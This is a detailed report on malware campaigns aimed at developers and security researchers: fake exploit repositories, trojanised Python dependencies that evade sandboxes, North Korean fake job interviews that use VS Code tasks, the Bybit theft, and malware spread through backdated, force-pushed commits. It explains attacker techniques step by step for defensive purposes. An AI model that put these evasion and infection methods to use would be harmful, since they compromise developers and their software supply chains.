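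The repository contained no exploit. Its download link led to a password-protected archive in the same repository, which held four files. One was an empty file whose name gave the password. Another was a broken program library that served only as a decoy. The third was the dropper, a program that installs other malware, and the fourth was a one-line script that started it. The dropper gave itself administrator rights, turned off Windows Defender and downloaded WebRAT. The attackers could then control the machine, record the screen, keystrokes, webcam and microphone, and steal from cryptocurrency wallets and from Telegram, Discord and Steam accounts.

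Security researchers often password-protect the dangerous files they exchange so that antivirus software doesn't delete them in transit. A password also prevents many automatic scanners from reading the contents, so the archive probably seemed normal to the intended victims while being harder for GitHub or an antivirus company to inspect.

This is the crudest of the four campaigns. The user has to open an archive and run an unknown Windows program, and there is no source code to read.

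### A clean exploit with a trojan in its dependencies

UT Austin's warning was about the ChocoPoC campaign, in which the exploits worked and the malware was in a dependency of a dependency. YesWeHack investigated the campaign with the security company Sekoia after nearly becoming a victim. In June 2026, YesWeHack's researchers started contributing to Nuclei, a public collection of tests for vulnerability scanners. On 25 June, a GitHub user suggested two exploits for a critical flaw in an add-on for Joomla, a program for running websites, and asked whether they could write a matching test.

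The researchers reviewed the code, its authors and every dependency before running anything. The second exploit needed a Python package called frint, which none of them knew. It had appeared on PyPI, the public Python registry, only a month earlier, and the owner of the exploit repository had opened their GitHub account two weeks before. frint in turn depended on another new package, skytext. For someone who skipped these checks, the infection would have gone as follows:

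1. The user installs the packages listed in the exploit's requirements.txt, and pip downloads frint.
2. pip also downloads skytext, because frint depends on it. skytext's description promised "Beautiful & Blazing Fast Terminal Colors for Python". Its author published it only in compiled form, so its main component had no readable source code. At this point the malware is on the disk but hasn't run.
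3. The user starts the exploit. Python loads skytext's compiled component and runs its opening function, as it does with any component of this kind.
4. The function looks for signs that an analyst is watching it, then checks the names of the files Python has loaded. It continues only if one of them is exploit_poc.py, the name of the exploit script. It also uses that name as the key to decrypt the next stage.
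5. It decrypts five small scripts and writes files into the folder where Python keeps installed packages. One is an altered copy of a standard packaging component. It changes the files' dates so that they don't look new.
6. The next time the user starts Python, the altered component launches a second, hidden copy of Python, which runs a downloader called choco.py.
7. The downloader fetches the final program from Mapbox, a legitimate service for online maps, where the attackers had stored it as if it were map data.

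The final program is a remote access trojan that steals browser data, text files and notes. It receives its commands through Mapbox too, so its traffic on a company network looks like someone using a map.

The fourth step hides the malware from sandbox tests. Registries and antivirus companies normally test a suspicious package by installing it alone in a sandbox and watching what happens. With skytext, nothing would happen, because exploit_poc.py wouldn't be there. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus products, had no detections for skytext. The YesWeHack researchers discovered the malware only after opening the compiled file in Ghidra, a tool for analyzing compiled programs, which they did because the packages and the account were so new.

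Restrictions on install scripts wouldn't have helped, because no malicious code ran during installation. The pip option that accepts only prebuilt packages wouldn't have helped either, since skytext was prebuilt.

YesWeHack and Sekoia found seven fake exploit repositories for prominent flaws in products such as FortiWeb, Ivanti Sentry and Check Point's VPN. The earliest dates from November 2025. The first three used different packages, slogsec and logcrypt.cryptography, but so many details matched that the investigators are highly confident that a single attacker was responsible. Two of the GitHub accounts used email addresses that apparently belonged to students in Indonesia and Turkey, and the investigators think most of the accounts were stolen.

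Downloads of skytext totalled about 2,400, mostly on Linux. This total doesn't show how many people were compromised, because download figures usually include automated copying by mirrors and scanners, and the malware did nothing without the right exploit. Downloads rose around the disclosure of the flaws that the fake exploits covered. They also rose on 5 May 2026, when a serious Linux flaw was in the news but there was no known fake exploit for it. YesWeHack suspects there was an earlier wave that nobody has found.

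The user who suggested the exploit was probably innocent. Researchers and automated accounts constantly share links to new exploits, so an attacker can publish a fake one and let others share it.

### How common malicious exploits are

The best-known estimate, that one exploit repository in ten is malicious, comes from the first version of the Leiden study. El Yadmani and colleagues labelled 4,893 of about 47,300 repositories malicious, or 10.3%, but have since cut that number by more than four-fifths. Maury (2022) was among those who reported the original estimate, in *Cybercriminals Use Fake Public PoCs to Spread Malware and Steal Data*.

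They had searched GitHub for CVE identifiers in April 2022 and downloaded the results. They extracted the internet addresses in the code and compared them with public blocklists and databases of reported abuse. They checked the Windows programs in the repositories on VirusTotal. They also decoded text written in hexadecimal and base64, two ways of representing data as ordinary characters, to look for hidden commands or addresses.

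A legitimate exploit can fail any of these checks. Antivirus products may flag a program because it exploits the flaw it is meant to demonstrate, or because it is a well-known hacking tool that the exploit uses. An internet address on a blocklist may have belonged to someone else when the author wrote the code, or it may appear only as an example in a help message. Encoded data is a normal part of many exploits.

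A revised version from June 2023 excluded known hacking tools and programs that VirusTotal had flagged for exploiting the flaw in question. The researchers also checked by hand how the code used the addresses and counted only 22 addresses as malicious. The new total was 899 malicious repositories out of 47,285, or 1.9%. The stricter rules probably explain most of the difference.

Some of the 899 repositories were also harmless. In 41, the hidden code came from an experiment by Curtis Brazzell, a security researcher who published exploits containing hidden code to see how many people would run them without checking them first. According to the Leiden team, a remarkably high number did. The total also includes forks, which are copies of a repository that other users make on GitHub, so a widely copied exploit counted many times.

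El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *SecurePoC*, addressed both problems. They collected exploits for flaws from 2016 to 2024 and had 20,423 distinct repositories after removing identical copies. They then built a tool, also called SecurePoC, that extracts URLs, IP addresses, compiled programs and encoded text from a repository and looks up what it can on VirusTotal and AbuseIPDB, a database of reported IP addresses. The tool gives an analyst a short list of items to check, with a median of two per repository compared with a median of 414 lines of code, and leaves the analyst to decide whether the repository is malicious.

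The team checked the reliability of the automatic labels on a random sample of 367 repositories in which the tool had found something. VirusTotal had flagged 281 programs and web addresses in the sample as malicious or suspicious. An analyst with more than eight years of experience reviewed them and judged 238, or 85%, to be likely false alarms. The other 43 were in 33 repositories.

Those 33 made up 10.5% of the 312 sampled repositories that contained a program or a web address. The team applied that rate to the 4,839 such repositories the tool had found in the whole collection, which gave an overall estimate of 508, or 2.5% of the collection.

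| Count | Repositories | Labelled malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden study, first version (2022) | About 47,300, including copies | 4,893 | 10.3% |
| Leiden study, revised (2023) | 47,285, including copies | 899 | 1.9% |
| SecurePoC, automatic labels only (2025) | 20,423 distinct | 1,973 | Just under 10% |
| SecurePoC, after manual review of a sample (2025) | 20,423 distinct | About 508, estimated | 2.5% |

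In the 2025 study, automatic labeling again flagged about 10% of repositories as malicious, and human review again rejected most of those labels. The original figure therefore seems to be roughly what anyone would get by accepting antivirus results for exploit code without checking them.

The 2.5% is also uncertain. With a sample of this size, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 370 to 700. El Yadmani and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because it leaves out internet addresses, encoded text, and any program or web address that VirusTotal hadn't flagged. They also checked 100 repositories in which the tool had found nothing. None was malicious, although the tool had missed encoded text in three. This result is reassuring, but it is still compatible with a few hundred malicious repositories among the nearly 14,000 in which the tool found nothing.

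Datadog's researchers tried the tool on the 49 MUT-1244 repositories, which weren't part of the collection. It decoded the script hidden in the Python exploits and pointed to the files with embedded malware. In the 45,000-line configure file, it found only harmless encoded strings, but it also reported the file's length, which the researchers thought would make any analyst suspicious. They said the tool made the repositories much easier to sort through. The study doesn't give a detection rate for this test.

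SecurePoC would have much more trouble detecting ChocoPoC, because it looks at the files in a repository, and the only trace of the malware there was the name of a package. The four counts in the table probably leave out repositories of this kind, and all the exploits they cover were for flaws catalogued before September 2024. If attackers are moving their malware into dependencies, the published figures may be becoming a less reliable guide to the risk.

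Popularity doesn't help distinguish malicious repositories from the rest. In the revised Leiden study, at least three-quarters of each group had no stars and no forks. In May 2023, half a year after the team reported its findings, 851 of the 899 malicious repositories were still on GitHub.

### Experts, beginners and other criminals

The four campaigns seem to have reached different people, though the evidence about victims varies widely. ZINC individually targeted experts: researchers who find and exploit flaws, professional penetration testers (who break into clients' systems with permission), and staff of security and technology companies. ChocoPoC's exploits were open to anyone but most attractive to people who need to test for a new flaw within days, mainly professionals.

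Kaspersky believes that WebRAT's operators were targeting students and inexperienced professionals, though it didn't identify any victims. It argues that a competent professional would quickly recognise WebRAT, which is well documented. This is convincing, since the operators made little effort to hide what they were installing. Kaspersky also argues that a competent professional studies exploits in an isolated environment without personal data, a webcam or a microphone, which is too generous to professionals. Some of ZINC's victims were professionals who had the malware on their working machines, and YesWeHack admits that urgency undermines good habits even among people who warn others never to run untrusted code. In *Hold*, an article for the security company SonicWall about a fake exploit for a WordPress plugin, Vhora adds that researchers are usually well equipped to spot such traps and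 can become overconfident as a result.

MUT-1244 had the widest range of victims. Datadog describes them as mostly security researchers and red teamers, who simulate attacks on their own employers or clients, along with people who wanted exploit code. The WordPress credentials suggest that some victims were criminals. Criminals are convenient targets because they hold valuable data and are unlikely to report its theft. For the same reason, they may be underrepresented in what is known about these campaigns.

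Attackers gain more from compromising an expert than a student, mainly because experts have more access. Penetration testers often work with elevated privileges and hold clients' passwords, confidential reports and details of flaws the clients haven't fixed. Experts also write the tools that other researchers use. In March 2026 a Chinese researcher known as Ch1ngg found one of the exploits from the ChocoPoC campaign inside MDUT Extend, a community tool for testing database security. People who used that tool could have been infected without visiting the attackers' repository.

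## Fake job interviews with a malicious coding task

A job candidate who refuses to open the test project will probably lose the job, whereas a security researcher who distrusts an exploit can look for another one. North Korean groups have used this pressure on candidates for years, mainly in a campaign called Contagious Interview, which Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, exposed in 2023. The campaign has run since at least 2022 and mostly targets web designers, engineers and cryptocurrency specialists, according to The Hacker News' *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (2026).

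### From the first message to the theft

OpenSourceMalware's *DPRK Contagious Interview “Fake Font” Abuses VS Code Tasks*, from January 2026, gives one of the fullest accounts of a single approach. A recruiter for what looks like a cryptocurrency or financial technology company writes to a developer on LinkedIn and praises their GitHub profile. The recruiter then asks the developer to complete a small coding assessment by cloning a repository and fixing a few bugs, which "should only take 30 minutes". The repository contains a web application with a proper README and the usual configuration for automated builds.

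The developer opens the folder in VS Code and trusts it, perhaps to get help from an AI assistant. A task in the project then starts the malware without showing a terminal. OpenSourceMalware estimates that the first program is running after two seconds and contacts the attackers' server within ten. By about thirty seconds, while the developer is still reading the instructions, a backdoor is copying the contents of cryptocurrency wallets.

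The first message puts the developer in the position of being assessed, so they wonder more about whether they are good enough for the company than whether it exists. A message from a stranger would look odd in most settings, but real recruiters contact people this way on LinkedIn. Looking up the employer may not help either. According to a joint warning by seven government agencies, quoted in *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers* (Starks, 2026), the attackers often impersonate legitimate AI and cryptocurrency companies and have also used recruiting services.

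Being asked to work on a repository is also normal, because many honest employers set coding tests. In the cases OpenSourceMalware described in December 2025, the attackers asked the target to "take a look at the code" and suggest fixes. That sounds like less of a commitment than running a program, so a developer who would hesitate to run an install command may still open the folder. Some of the attackers instead posed as clients on freelance sites such as Upwork and Fiverr. Freelancers with several clients often open unfamiliar projects, so another one doesn't stand out.

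In *How I Almost Got Hacked By A 'Job Interview'* (2025), freelance developer David Dodda described how time pressure nearly led him to run a malicious test project. The man who contacted him had a LinkedIn profile with a senior post at a software company and more than 1,000 connections. He offered Dodda part-time work on a property platform, arranged a call, and sent the project to complete beforehand. Dodda usually ran unfamiliar code in a container, a partly isolated environment, but he skipped this step because he was running late and had about half an hour before the call. He fixed some bugs and was about to start the program when he asked his editor's AI agent to check it for anything suspicious. The agent found a disguised function among the site's administrator features that would have downloaded and run more code. Dodda didn't establish the sender's identity.

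*North Korean Attackers Hit 30,000 Devices and Steal $10.7m* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attackers sometimes have the candidate run the files during the technical interview. This is probably harder to resist than an emailed assignment, because the interviewer is waiting and a candidate who stops to read a configuration file may look slow or rude.

Dozens of people have told OpenSourceMalware's researcher that the campaign compromised them, and they typically didn't know that they had lost their cryptocurrency because they opened the project. Some candidates may have reasons to keep quiet. Someone who opened the test on a work laptop would have to tell their employer that they had infected it while looking for another job.

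Greig (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* that the attackers may keep access to a candidate's machine after emptying the wallets. They do so in the hope that another technology company will hire that person, which would give them a way into the new employer's systems. They also copy identity documents, which other North Koreans have used to get jobs.

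### From project files to editor tasks

In the attacks that Unit 42 first described, the malicious JavaScript came inside the project or in an npm package that the project used. The candidate had to install the dependencies or start the program. In *DeceptiveDevelopment targets freelance developers* (2025), Matěj Havránek of the security company ESET documented a simple way of hiding the code. The attackers put it on the same line as a long comment, so far to the right that it was off the screen unless the editor wrapped long lines. They usually chose a part of the program unrelated to the candidate's task.

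By moving the code into npm packages, the attackers left even less to find in the project and could use one package in many fake tests. By October 2025, the security company Socket had counted 338 malicious npm packages from the campaign, with more than 50,000 downloads. As with ChocoPoC's packages, the download count doesn't show how many people the attackers infected.

The attackers also tried ClickFix, a technique that doesn't need a repository. A web page shows the visitor an invented problem, with instructions to fix it by pasting a command into a terminal. On the fake interview sites, the problem was typically with the candidate's camera. The technique works on people who can't program, but an experienced developer has good reason to be suspicious of a website's instructions to run a terminal command.

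OpenSourceMalware's December 2025 report described the move to VS Code tasks that start when a folder opens. The earliest example in the report dates from April 2025, but the attackers began using the method in earnest only in mid-November, and added task files to some of their older repositories. Developers are often told to read a stranger's code before running it, and many would open the folder in their editor to do so. A candidate who did this could start the malware by clicking through the trust prompt.

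Thijs Xhaflaire of Jamf, a company that manages and secures Apple devices, reported more cases in *Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual Studio Code* (2026). On a Mac, the task fetched JavaScript from a server and passed it directly to Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. The task kept running even if the user closed VS Code. This created a backdoor that contacted its operators every five seconds and ran whatever code they returned. Comments in one of the later scripts suggested to Xhaflaire that an AI tool had helped write it.

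Xhaflaire also submitted the repository that led OpenSourceMalware to the "Fake Font" version. In this version, the task didn't have to fetch the first program from a server because the project already contained it, under the name of a common icon font. Web projects usually contain font files, and people rarely read them. The attackers labelled the task as a check for coding errors. OpenSourceMalware found 17 such repositories. The 14 it analysed contained 11 different programs, though it had expected them all to contain the same one. The largest program was about a hundred times the size of the smallest. A scanner looking for an exact copy of one would have missed most of the others.

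| First reported or seen | Where the malicious code is | What the candidate does to start it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The project's own JavaScript | Starts the program |
| 2023 | An npm package the project uses | Installs the dependencies or starts the program |
| By 2025 | A fake interview website | Pastes a command into a terminal |
| April 2025, common from November | A server that a VS Code task contacts | Opens the folder and trusts it |
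| January 2026 | A fake font file that a VS Code task runs | Opens the folder and trusts it |

Microsoft's 2026 changes to VS Code's defaults should make the editor method less reliable, but attackers still use the older methods. The agencies' September 2026 warning covers malicious npm packages as well as projects with automatic tasks.

The repositories' histories are poor evidence of how old or active a project is. OpenSourceMalware found several with hundreds of commits, apparently made by a small set of invented developers, and others that copied them. One repository seemed to date from September 2025 but hadn't come up in the researchers' earlier searches. They concluded somebody had faked the dates, which is easy because Git accepts whatever date the author's computer supplies.

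### What the malware does

BeaverTail is usually the first substantial piece of malware to arrive. It is written in JavaScript, so anyone who can run a JavaScript test project can already run it. The version that OpenSourceMalware analyzed in December 2025 searched for at least 43 browser-extension cryptocurrency wallets. It also collected saved logins, session cookies and the macOS password database, then compressed and uploaded them. It then downloaded InvisibleFerret, which makes BeaverTail both an infostealer and a loader. In the fake font attack, OpenSourceMalware uses the same name for a much smaller program that only fetches the next stage, so a victim can't tell from the name alone what was stolen.

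InvisibleFerret is a Python backdoor that runs on Windows, macOS and Linux. The attackers' loader installs Python first if the machine doesn't have it. The backdoor takes commands from a server, records keystrokes and sets itself to restart after a reboot so that the attackers keep their access. It also monitors the clipboard, and when the user copies a cryptocurrency address to send money, it replaces the address with one belonging to the attackers. The swap is easy to miss because few people check every character of a pasted address.

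OtterCookie does much of the same work. Motoda and Koike (2025) report in *Additional Features of OtterCookie Malware Used by WaterPlum* that the group has used it since September 2024. WaterPlum is another name for the people behind Contagious Interview. The developers have added features quickly. The first of the four versions that the paper describes could only steal files. The fourth, from April 2025, could also steal passwords from Chrome and data from MetaMask, a popular wallet, and it checked whether it was running in a virtual machine, where an analyst might be studying it.

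Rintaro Koike and Ryu Hiyoshi of NTT Security, a Japanese security company, described the group's newer malware family, StoatWaffle, in March 2026. It comes in blockchain-themed VS Code projects and starts when the victim trusts the folder. Japanese police found variants of it on victims' devices, along with BeaverTail, InvisibleFerret, OtterCookie and another program, OtterCandy. Mascellino reports that the attackers generally used infostealers and remote access trojans to take browser passwords, keystrokes, screenshots, identity documents, and the private keys and recovery phrases that control wallets.

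The families overlap because the attackers replace and combine them. According to NTT Security Japan, OtterCandy has features of both OtterCookie and an older trojan called RATatouille. The differences matter little to a victim because any of these programs may have downloaded another. It is safest to assume that the attackers have every credential on the machine.

### Slow Pisces and its chosen targets

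Contagious Interview infects many people and then checks what they have. A second North Korean group, which Unit 42 calls Slow Pisces and the FBI calls TraderTraitor, chooses its targets before infecting them. Prashil Pattni of Unit 42 described the group's method in *Slow Pisces Targets Developers With Coding Challenges and Introduces New Customized Python Malware* (2025).

The group's members posed as recruiters on LinkedIn and sent cryptocurrency developers a harmless PDF with a job description. Those who applied received a second PDF with several tasks, one of which linked to a GitHub repository. The project was usually an adapted copy of an open-source program that displayed share prices, football statistics, weather data or cryptocurrency prices. Such a program has an obvious reason to request data from the internet, and the project used several sources, all but one of them genuine.

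The attackers ran the remaining data source, which returned ordinary data in the correct format to almost everyone. Pattni thinks the server used the visitor's IP address and location, along with the time and details of the request, to select targets. The attackers had chosen the developer on LinkedIn and knew roughly when and from where to expect a connection. A researcher who later found and ran the repository would have seen a working program that displayed share prices.

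The code in the repository also showed few signs of the attack. Programs that execute text from the internet usually use one of a few well-known functions, which a reviewer can search for. In its Python projects, Slow Pisces instead used a function that reads YAML, a common text format for settings and data. The older, unsafe way of calling this function allows the text to run commands. Many honest programmers have made the mistake of calling it this way, so even someone who noticed the call might have thought it was just careless.

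If the server approved the visitor, it sent a small program called RN Loader, which reported basic details about the machine. On a Mac, a second program, RN Stealer, then listed the installed applications and copied the user's password database, SSH keys and configuration files for Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Both programs ran in memory and left little on the disk. Pattni suggests that the attackers used this initial data to decide whether a victim was worth pursuing further.

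This method takes more work per victim than Contagious Interview's, but a single theft can bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. In December 2024, American and Japanese authorities blamed TraderTraitor for stealing cryptocurrency worth about 48.2 billion yen from DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, according to the Japanese National Police Agency's *Alert*. The FBI put the loss at $308 million and said the theft began in March 2024, when a supposed recruiter on LinkedIn contacted an employee of Ginco, a wallet software company that supplied DMM, and sent a link to a Python script on GitHub as a pre-employment test. The employee copied the script to a personal GitHub page, and the attackers gained access. In May, they used the employee's session cookies to get into Ginco's internal communications, and then probably altered a genuine transfer request from someone at DMM.

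### The Safe{Wallet} developer and the Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, attackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, in the largest cryptocurrency theft known at the time. Several Bybit employees had to approve transfers from the wallet that held the money, and they did so through a website called Safe{Wallet}. Five days later, Safe, the company behind the website, said the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's machine and used it to make a malicious transaction look ordinary.

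Safe published more detail on 6 March, with findings from Mandiant, the incident response company owned by Google. The developer was one of very few people with the access needed to work on Safe's live systems. On 4 February, a project on the developer's Mac contacted a web address that the attackers controlled. The project appeared to be a stock investment simulator and used Docker, which runs programs in containers. The investigators found traces of it in the Downloads folder.

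The attackers then stole session tokens for Safe's account with Amazon's cloud service, which let them bypass the second factor that Safe required its developers to log in with. They tried and failed to register their own second-factor device, so they kept using the developer's sessions. They studied the systems for about two weeks. By 19 February, they had added JavaScript to the Safe{Wallet} website that did nothing unless someone was using Bybit's wallet. Two days later, Bybit's employees approved what looked on their screens like a routine transfer but actually gave the attackers control of the wallet. The attackers removed their code from the website about two minutes later.

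The case closely resembles Slow Pisces' coding challenges, down to the theme of share prices. But nobody has published evidence that the developer was taking part in a job interview. Safe and Mandiant said only that the files suggested someone had used social engineering to trick the developer into running the project. The attackers had deleted their malware and cleared the machine's command history, and the project itself was gone. Mandiant had seen the same group use a different pretext in 2024, asking a developer on Telegram to help fix a faulty Docker project, and the group may have done the same here.

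The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor on 26 February. Whatever pretext they used, the attackers compromised the laptop of a developer who didn't work for the company they robbed, and stole $1.5 billion 17 days later.

### What the 30,000 infected devices are

The most widely repeated figures about Contagious Interview, 30,000 infected devices in more than 100 countries and 7,000 compromised cryptocurrency wallets, come from a joint advisory of 18 September 2026. Japan's National Police Agency and National Cybersecurity Office issued it with the FBI, the US Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, Australia's cyber security agency and two German intelligence services. The findings on the group's methods came from Japanese police, the FBI and private companies that shared information with them, according to *Guidance Issued for North Korean Threat Actor* (gHale, 2026).

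The figures cover only about eight months, from around December 2025 to July 2026. News reports that leave out the dates make them look like totals for the whole campaign, which began in 2022 or earlier. If the number of infected devices is right, the group infected more than 3,700 a month, and the total since 2022 is presumably larger.

The figure of 30,000 is an estimate of infected machines, and one person may own several. As 三村 (2026) words it in *警察庁、北朝鮮 WaterPlum：ウォータープラムとIT労働者の実態を公表*, an article for a Japanese security news site, the Japanese police refer to computers "thought" to be infected. The figure is also not a count of fake interviews, because people outside an interview can install the npm packages the group publishes, and infected developers can pass the malware on through their own repositories.

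The attackers took funds or credentials from each of the 7,000 wallets, so an unknown share of the owners may have lost a password or key but no money so far. Starks says the money came from the 7,000 wallets, but the advisory lists the transfers, which total at least 1.7 billion yen ($10.71 million), as a separate finding. gHale reports that the transfers went to North Korea. 三村 says more narrowly that they went to wallets the group controls, which investigators can see on a blockchain.

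The money would average about $1,500 per wallet across 7,000 wallets, but that figure is of little use because nobody has said how many of them the attackers emptied. The total is also a minimum. Greig mentions a similar campaign, reported in April 2026, in which attackers using the same malware stole up to $12 million. The two amounts may overlap, so adding them could count some of the money twice.

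The Bybit theft brought in about 140 times as much as the advisory's total for 30,000 devices, which suggests that the number of infected machines is a poor guide to the damage these methods can do. The larger campaign is still harmful, because most of its victims are individuals who lose their own savings, and each infected developer is a possible route to an employer.

### How researchers connect the groups to North Korea

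In 2023, Unit 42 had only moderate confidence that North Korea was behind Contagious Interview. The evidence has become much stronger since, largely because of another North Korean scheme, in which the state's IT workers take remote jobs abroad under false identities. To appear local, they connect remotely to employers' laptops kept in an accomplice's home, which investigators call a laptop farm.

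Japanese police dismantled a laptop farm in Japan for the first time during the investigation behind the advisory. The agencies found that the interview attackers and the IT workers had used the same internet addresses to reach laptop farms, use crowdsourcing services and apply for jobs at a Japanese cryptocurrency exchange. They also concluded that some of the attackers are IT workers themselves. An outsider could copy the group's malware, but would find it much harder to share its internet connections, accomplices and staff.

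According to gHale, two of the seven agencies, the Japanese police and the FBI, also assess that both operate under the 313 General Bureau, part of the North Korean ruling party's Munitions Industry Department. The security company DTEX had reached a similar conclusion in June 2025, according to The Hacker News.

The attackers' network connections also suggest a link to North Korea. Trend Micro's *北朝鮮背景のサイバー犯罪を支えるロシアのネットワークインフラ*, on the Russian networks behind North Korean cybercrime, traces activity linked to the campaign to several ranges of Russian IP addresses. The ranges belong to two companies, in Khabarovsk and in Khasan, which is a mile from the North Korean border. The attackers had hidden these addresses behind commercial VPNs, proxies and rented servers. An address near the border doesn't prove who was using it, but Trend Micro also found apparent North Korean IT workers connecting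 home through two Russian addresses and two in North Korea.

The public evidence linking the Bybit theft to North Korea is mostly the movement of the money. The FBI's announcement listed cryptocurrency addresses but didn't explain how the bureau had identified the group. Independent investigators, including one known as ZachXBT, showed that the thieves had mixed some of the Bybit money with the proceeds of earlier thefts already linked to North Korea. Mandiant also identified the group, using separate evidence from its work inside Safe's systems.

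The many names for these attackers make the evidence look more confused than it is. The people behind Contagious Interview are also called Famous Chollima, DeceptiveDevelopment, PurpleBravo, UNC5342, Void Dokkaebi and WaterPlum, among other names. TraderTraitor is also called Slow Pisces, Jade Sleet and UNC4899. Each security company groups the attacks it sees among its own customers and names the group. It often can't tell whether a competitor's group is the same one, because neither company publishes all its data. Adopting the competitor's name would mean vouching for attacks it hasn't examined.

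NTT Security Japan divides WaterPlum into several clusters that share some malware and develop the rest separately, and counts Contagious Interview as only one of its campaigns. Two companies could therefore study different parts of WaterPlum and reasonably give them different names. "Lazarus" is the most confusing name. OpenSourceMalware uses it for Contagious Interview, the Japanese police describe TraderTraitor as part of the Lazarus Group, and some reporters use it for nearly any North Korean hacking. Someone who reads that Lazarus runs fake interviews and also robbed Bybit could easily conclude that one team did both, which the evidence doesn't show.

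Attribution is weakest for individual repositories. OpenSourceMalware linked the December 2025 projects to North Korea mainly through the malware and a server that public lists already associated with Lazarus. Such lists rely on earlier attributions, so an early mistake can spread from one report to the next. OpenSourceMalware acknowledged that the new method might come from criminals who had copied and developed the campaign's techniques. This would have been easy, because a researcher had published a demonstration of malicious VS Code tasks in June 2025. The recovered malware makes North Korea the better explanation for those projects, but a similar task file alone would be very weak evidence of North Korean involvement.

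Newer clusters raise the same problem. In June 2026, the email security company Proofpoint reported on a cluster it calls UNK_DeadDrop, using the prefix UNK for activity it hasn't yet seen enough of to assign to an established group. A company's security team that finds a malicious coding test will often be unable to identify the group behind it either, because the team has a repository and a server address but no laptop farm to search. The team can still respond properly, because it can cancel the stolen credentials without knowing who took them.

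## How infected developers' own repositories spread the attack

Many people who fall for a fake interview also publish code that colleagues and strangers trust. Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware*, from April 2026, describes how the group behind Contagious Interview, which the company calls Void Dokkaebi, has used such code to spread malware. The next victims download the malware along with a colleague's project, or one they have used for years, without ever hearing from a recruiter.

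Researchers at OpenSourceMalware call this part of the operation PolinRider. The attackers get into developers' machines through the interviews, then use that access to alter the developers' repositories, as The Hacker News explains. PolinRider has reached thousands of projects. Other attackers had tried something similar by 2020. GitHub's *The Octopus Scanner Malware* describes malware that altered projects made in NetBeans, a Java editor, so that every build produced infected program files. Investigators found it in 26 projects, according to CNCF's *The Octopus Scanner Malware*, an entry in an industry foundation's list of such attacks.

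### A file that travels with the code

An infected test project can spread without any further work by the attackers. A candidate clones it, finishes the exercise and uploads the result to their own GitHub account, perhaps as a portfolio piece. The upload includes the malicious VS Code task, stored in the project's .vscode folder, which file browsers usually hide. Anyone who clones the candidate's copy, trusts the folder and lets the task run gets the same malware. The malware can also spread if the candidate reuses parts of the test project in other work.

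A malicious dependency can also spread through developers' own repositories. OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider DPRK Attack Expands Across GitHub* (2026) describes a fake company called ShoeVista that asked candidates to build an online shoe shop. The project's dependencies included a malicious npm package disguised as an add-on for Tailwind, a popular tool for styling web pages. The researchers found 34 candidates who had put their shops on GitHub with the package still listed as a dependency. None of these copies had stars or forks, so probably few people downloaded them.

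Adding the .vscode folder to .gitignore, a list of files that Git should leave out of commits, should stop developers from accidentally adding an infected folder to another project. Trend Micro recommends this step and expects it to block the passive route entirely, which seems too optimistic. Git keeps tracking any file already in a repository, even if .gitignore lists it, and a cloned test project already contains the task file.

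Trend Micro also compares the spread to a worm. The comparison is loose, because each new infection through a task file requires one person to publish the file and another to trust the folder. VS Code's 2026 defaults make it less likely that someone will trust a folder without thinking.

### Rewriting a commit that already exists

The attackers also spread the malware themselves, using their remote access to a victim's machine. They add a disguised JavaScript loader to the end of a file in one of the victim's repositories, placing it off the right edge of the screen, as in some of the fake interview projects. They prefer configuration files that build tools run as code. OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Confirmed Footprint Grows 6.5x Since March* (2026) reports that 94% of the 2,417 infected repositories in its July search had the loader in such a file. In about half of the 2,417, the file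 was postcss.config.mjs, a short styling settings file that comes with most new Next.js websites and that developers rarely open.

The attackers insert the loader by altering a commit the developer has already made. A new commit would appear in the project's history with the current date, and the developer might wonder where it came from.

A commit is a saved set of changes with a record of who made them, when and why. Git takes the name, email address and date from the author's computer without checking them. Developers can also amend their latest commit, for instance to fix a typo, and Git then replaces it with a new one. If they have already uploaded the original, they can force-push the new version to replace it on the hosting site.

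The attackers automate this with a Windows script:

1. The script copies the author's name, email address, message and date from the latest commit.
2. It sets the computer's clock back to that date. Git normally keeps the original date when someone amends a commit, but it also records the time of the amendment, which would otherwise give the attackers away.
3. It amends the commit to include the loader, and skips any checks that the developer has set to run before each commit.
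4. It corrects the clock and force-pushes the result with the developer's own access to the hosting site.

The history still shows the same author, message and date. Only the commit's identifier has to change, because Git calculates it from the commit's contents. Few people would notice, since the identifier is a long string of letters and digits that people rarely memorise.

OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Jumps the Fence to Go, Packagist, npm, PyPI* gives an example from 23 June 2026, when the attackers took over a developer's GitHub account and rewrote several repositories almost at once. The visible history showed no commit from that day because the attackers had force-pushed one dated 3 May.

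Removing the loader from a repository isn't enough while the developer's machine is still infected. In April, OpenSourceMalware found a repository with two versions of the loader in different files, which suggests the attackers had run their tools on the same victim twice. The remote access trojan that Trend Micro analysed also adds code to VS Code, Cursor and GitHub Desktop, which a developer may open every day.

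### From one laptop to other people's software

An infected developer who can change an organisation's code exposes far more people than one with only a few personal projects. Trend Micro found signs of the infection in at least five repositories belonging to DataStax, a database company, between 31 January and 3 February 2026. On 2 March, the attackers force-pushed malicious commits to four repositories of Neutralinojs, a toolkit for building desktop programs that has about 8,400 stars. They backdated the commits by 5 to 35 days, and nobody noticed for three days. Trend Micro couldn't confirm how the attackers got in, but the evidence is consistent with a contributor having fallen for the interview lure.

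How far the malware spreads from there depends partly on how a programming language distributes its packages. The npm and PyPI registries keep their own copy of each release, and a maintainer needs a separate credential to upload a new release. Go and Packagist, the main registry for PHP, take the code from the repository, so anyone who can push to it can also publish a new version. By July, OpenSourceMalware had found traces of the campaign in more than 80 Go packages and ten Packagist packages. The loader is written in JavaScript, but the attackers can start it from a VS Code task, so it also works in a PHP project.

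As far as OpenSourceMalware could tell, none of the rewritten commits had reached npm, and the researchers saw no malicious release on PyPI from the account taken over in June. A separate publishing credential helps, but a maintainer who hasn't noticed the loader may still include it in the next release, and The Hacker News reports that the attackers have also hijacked maintainers' accounts to publish malicious packages.

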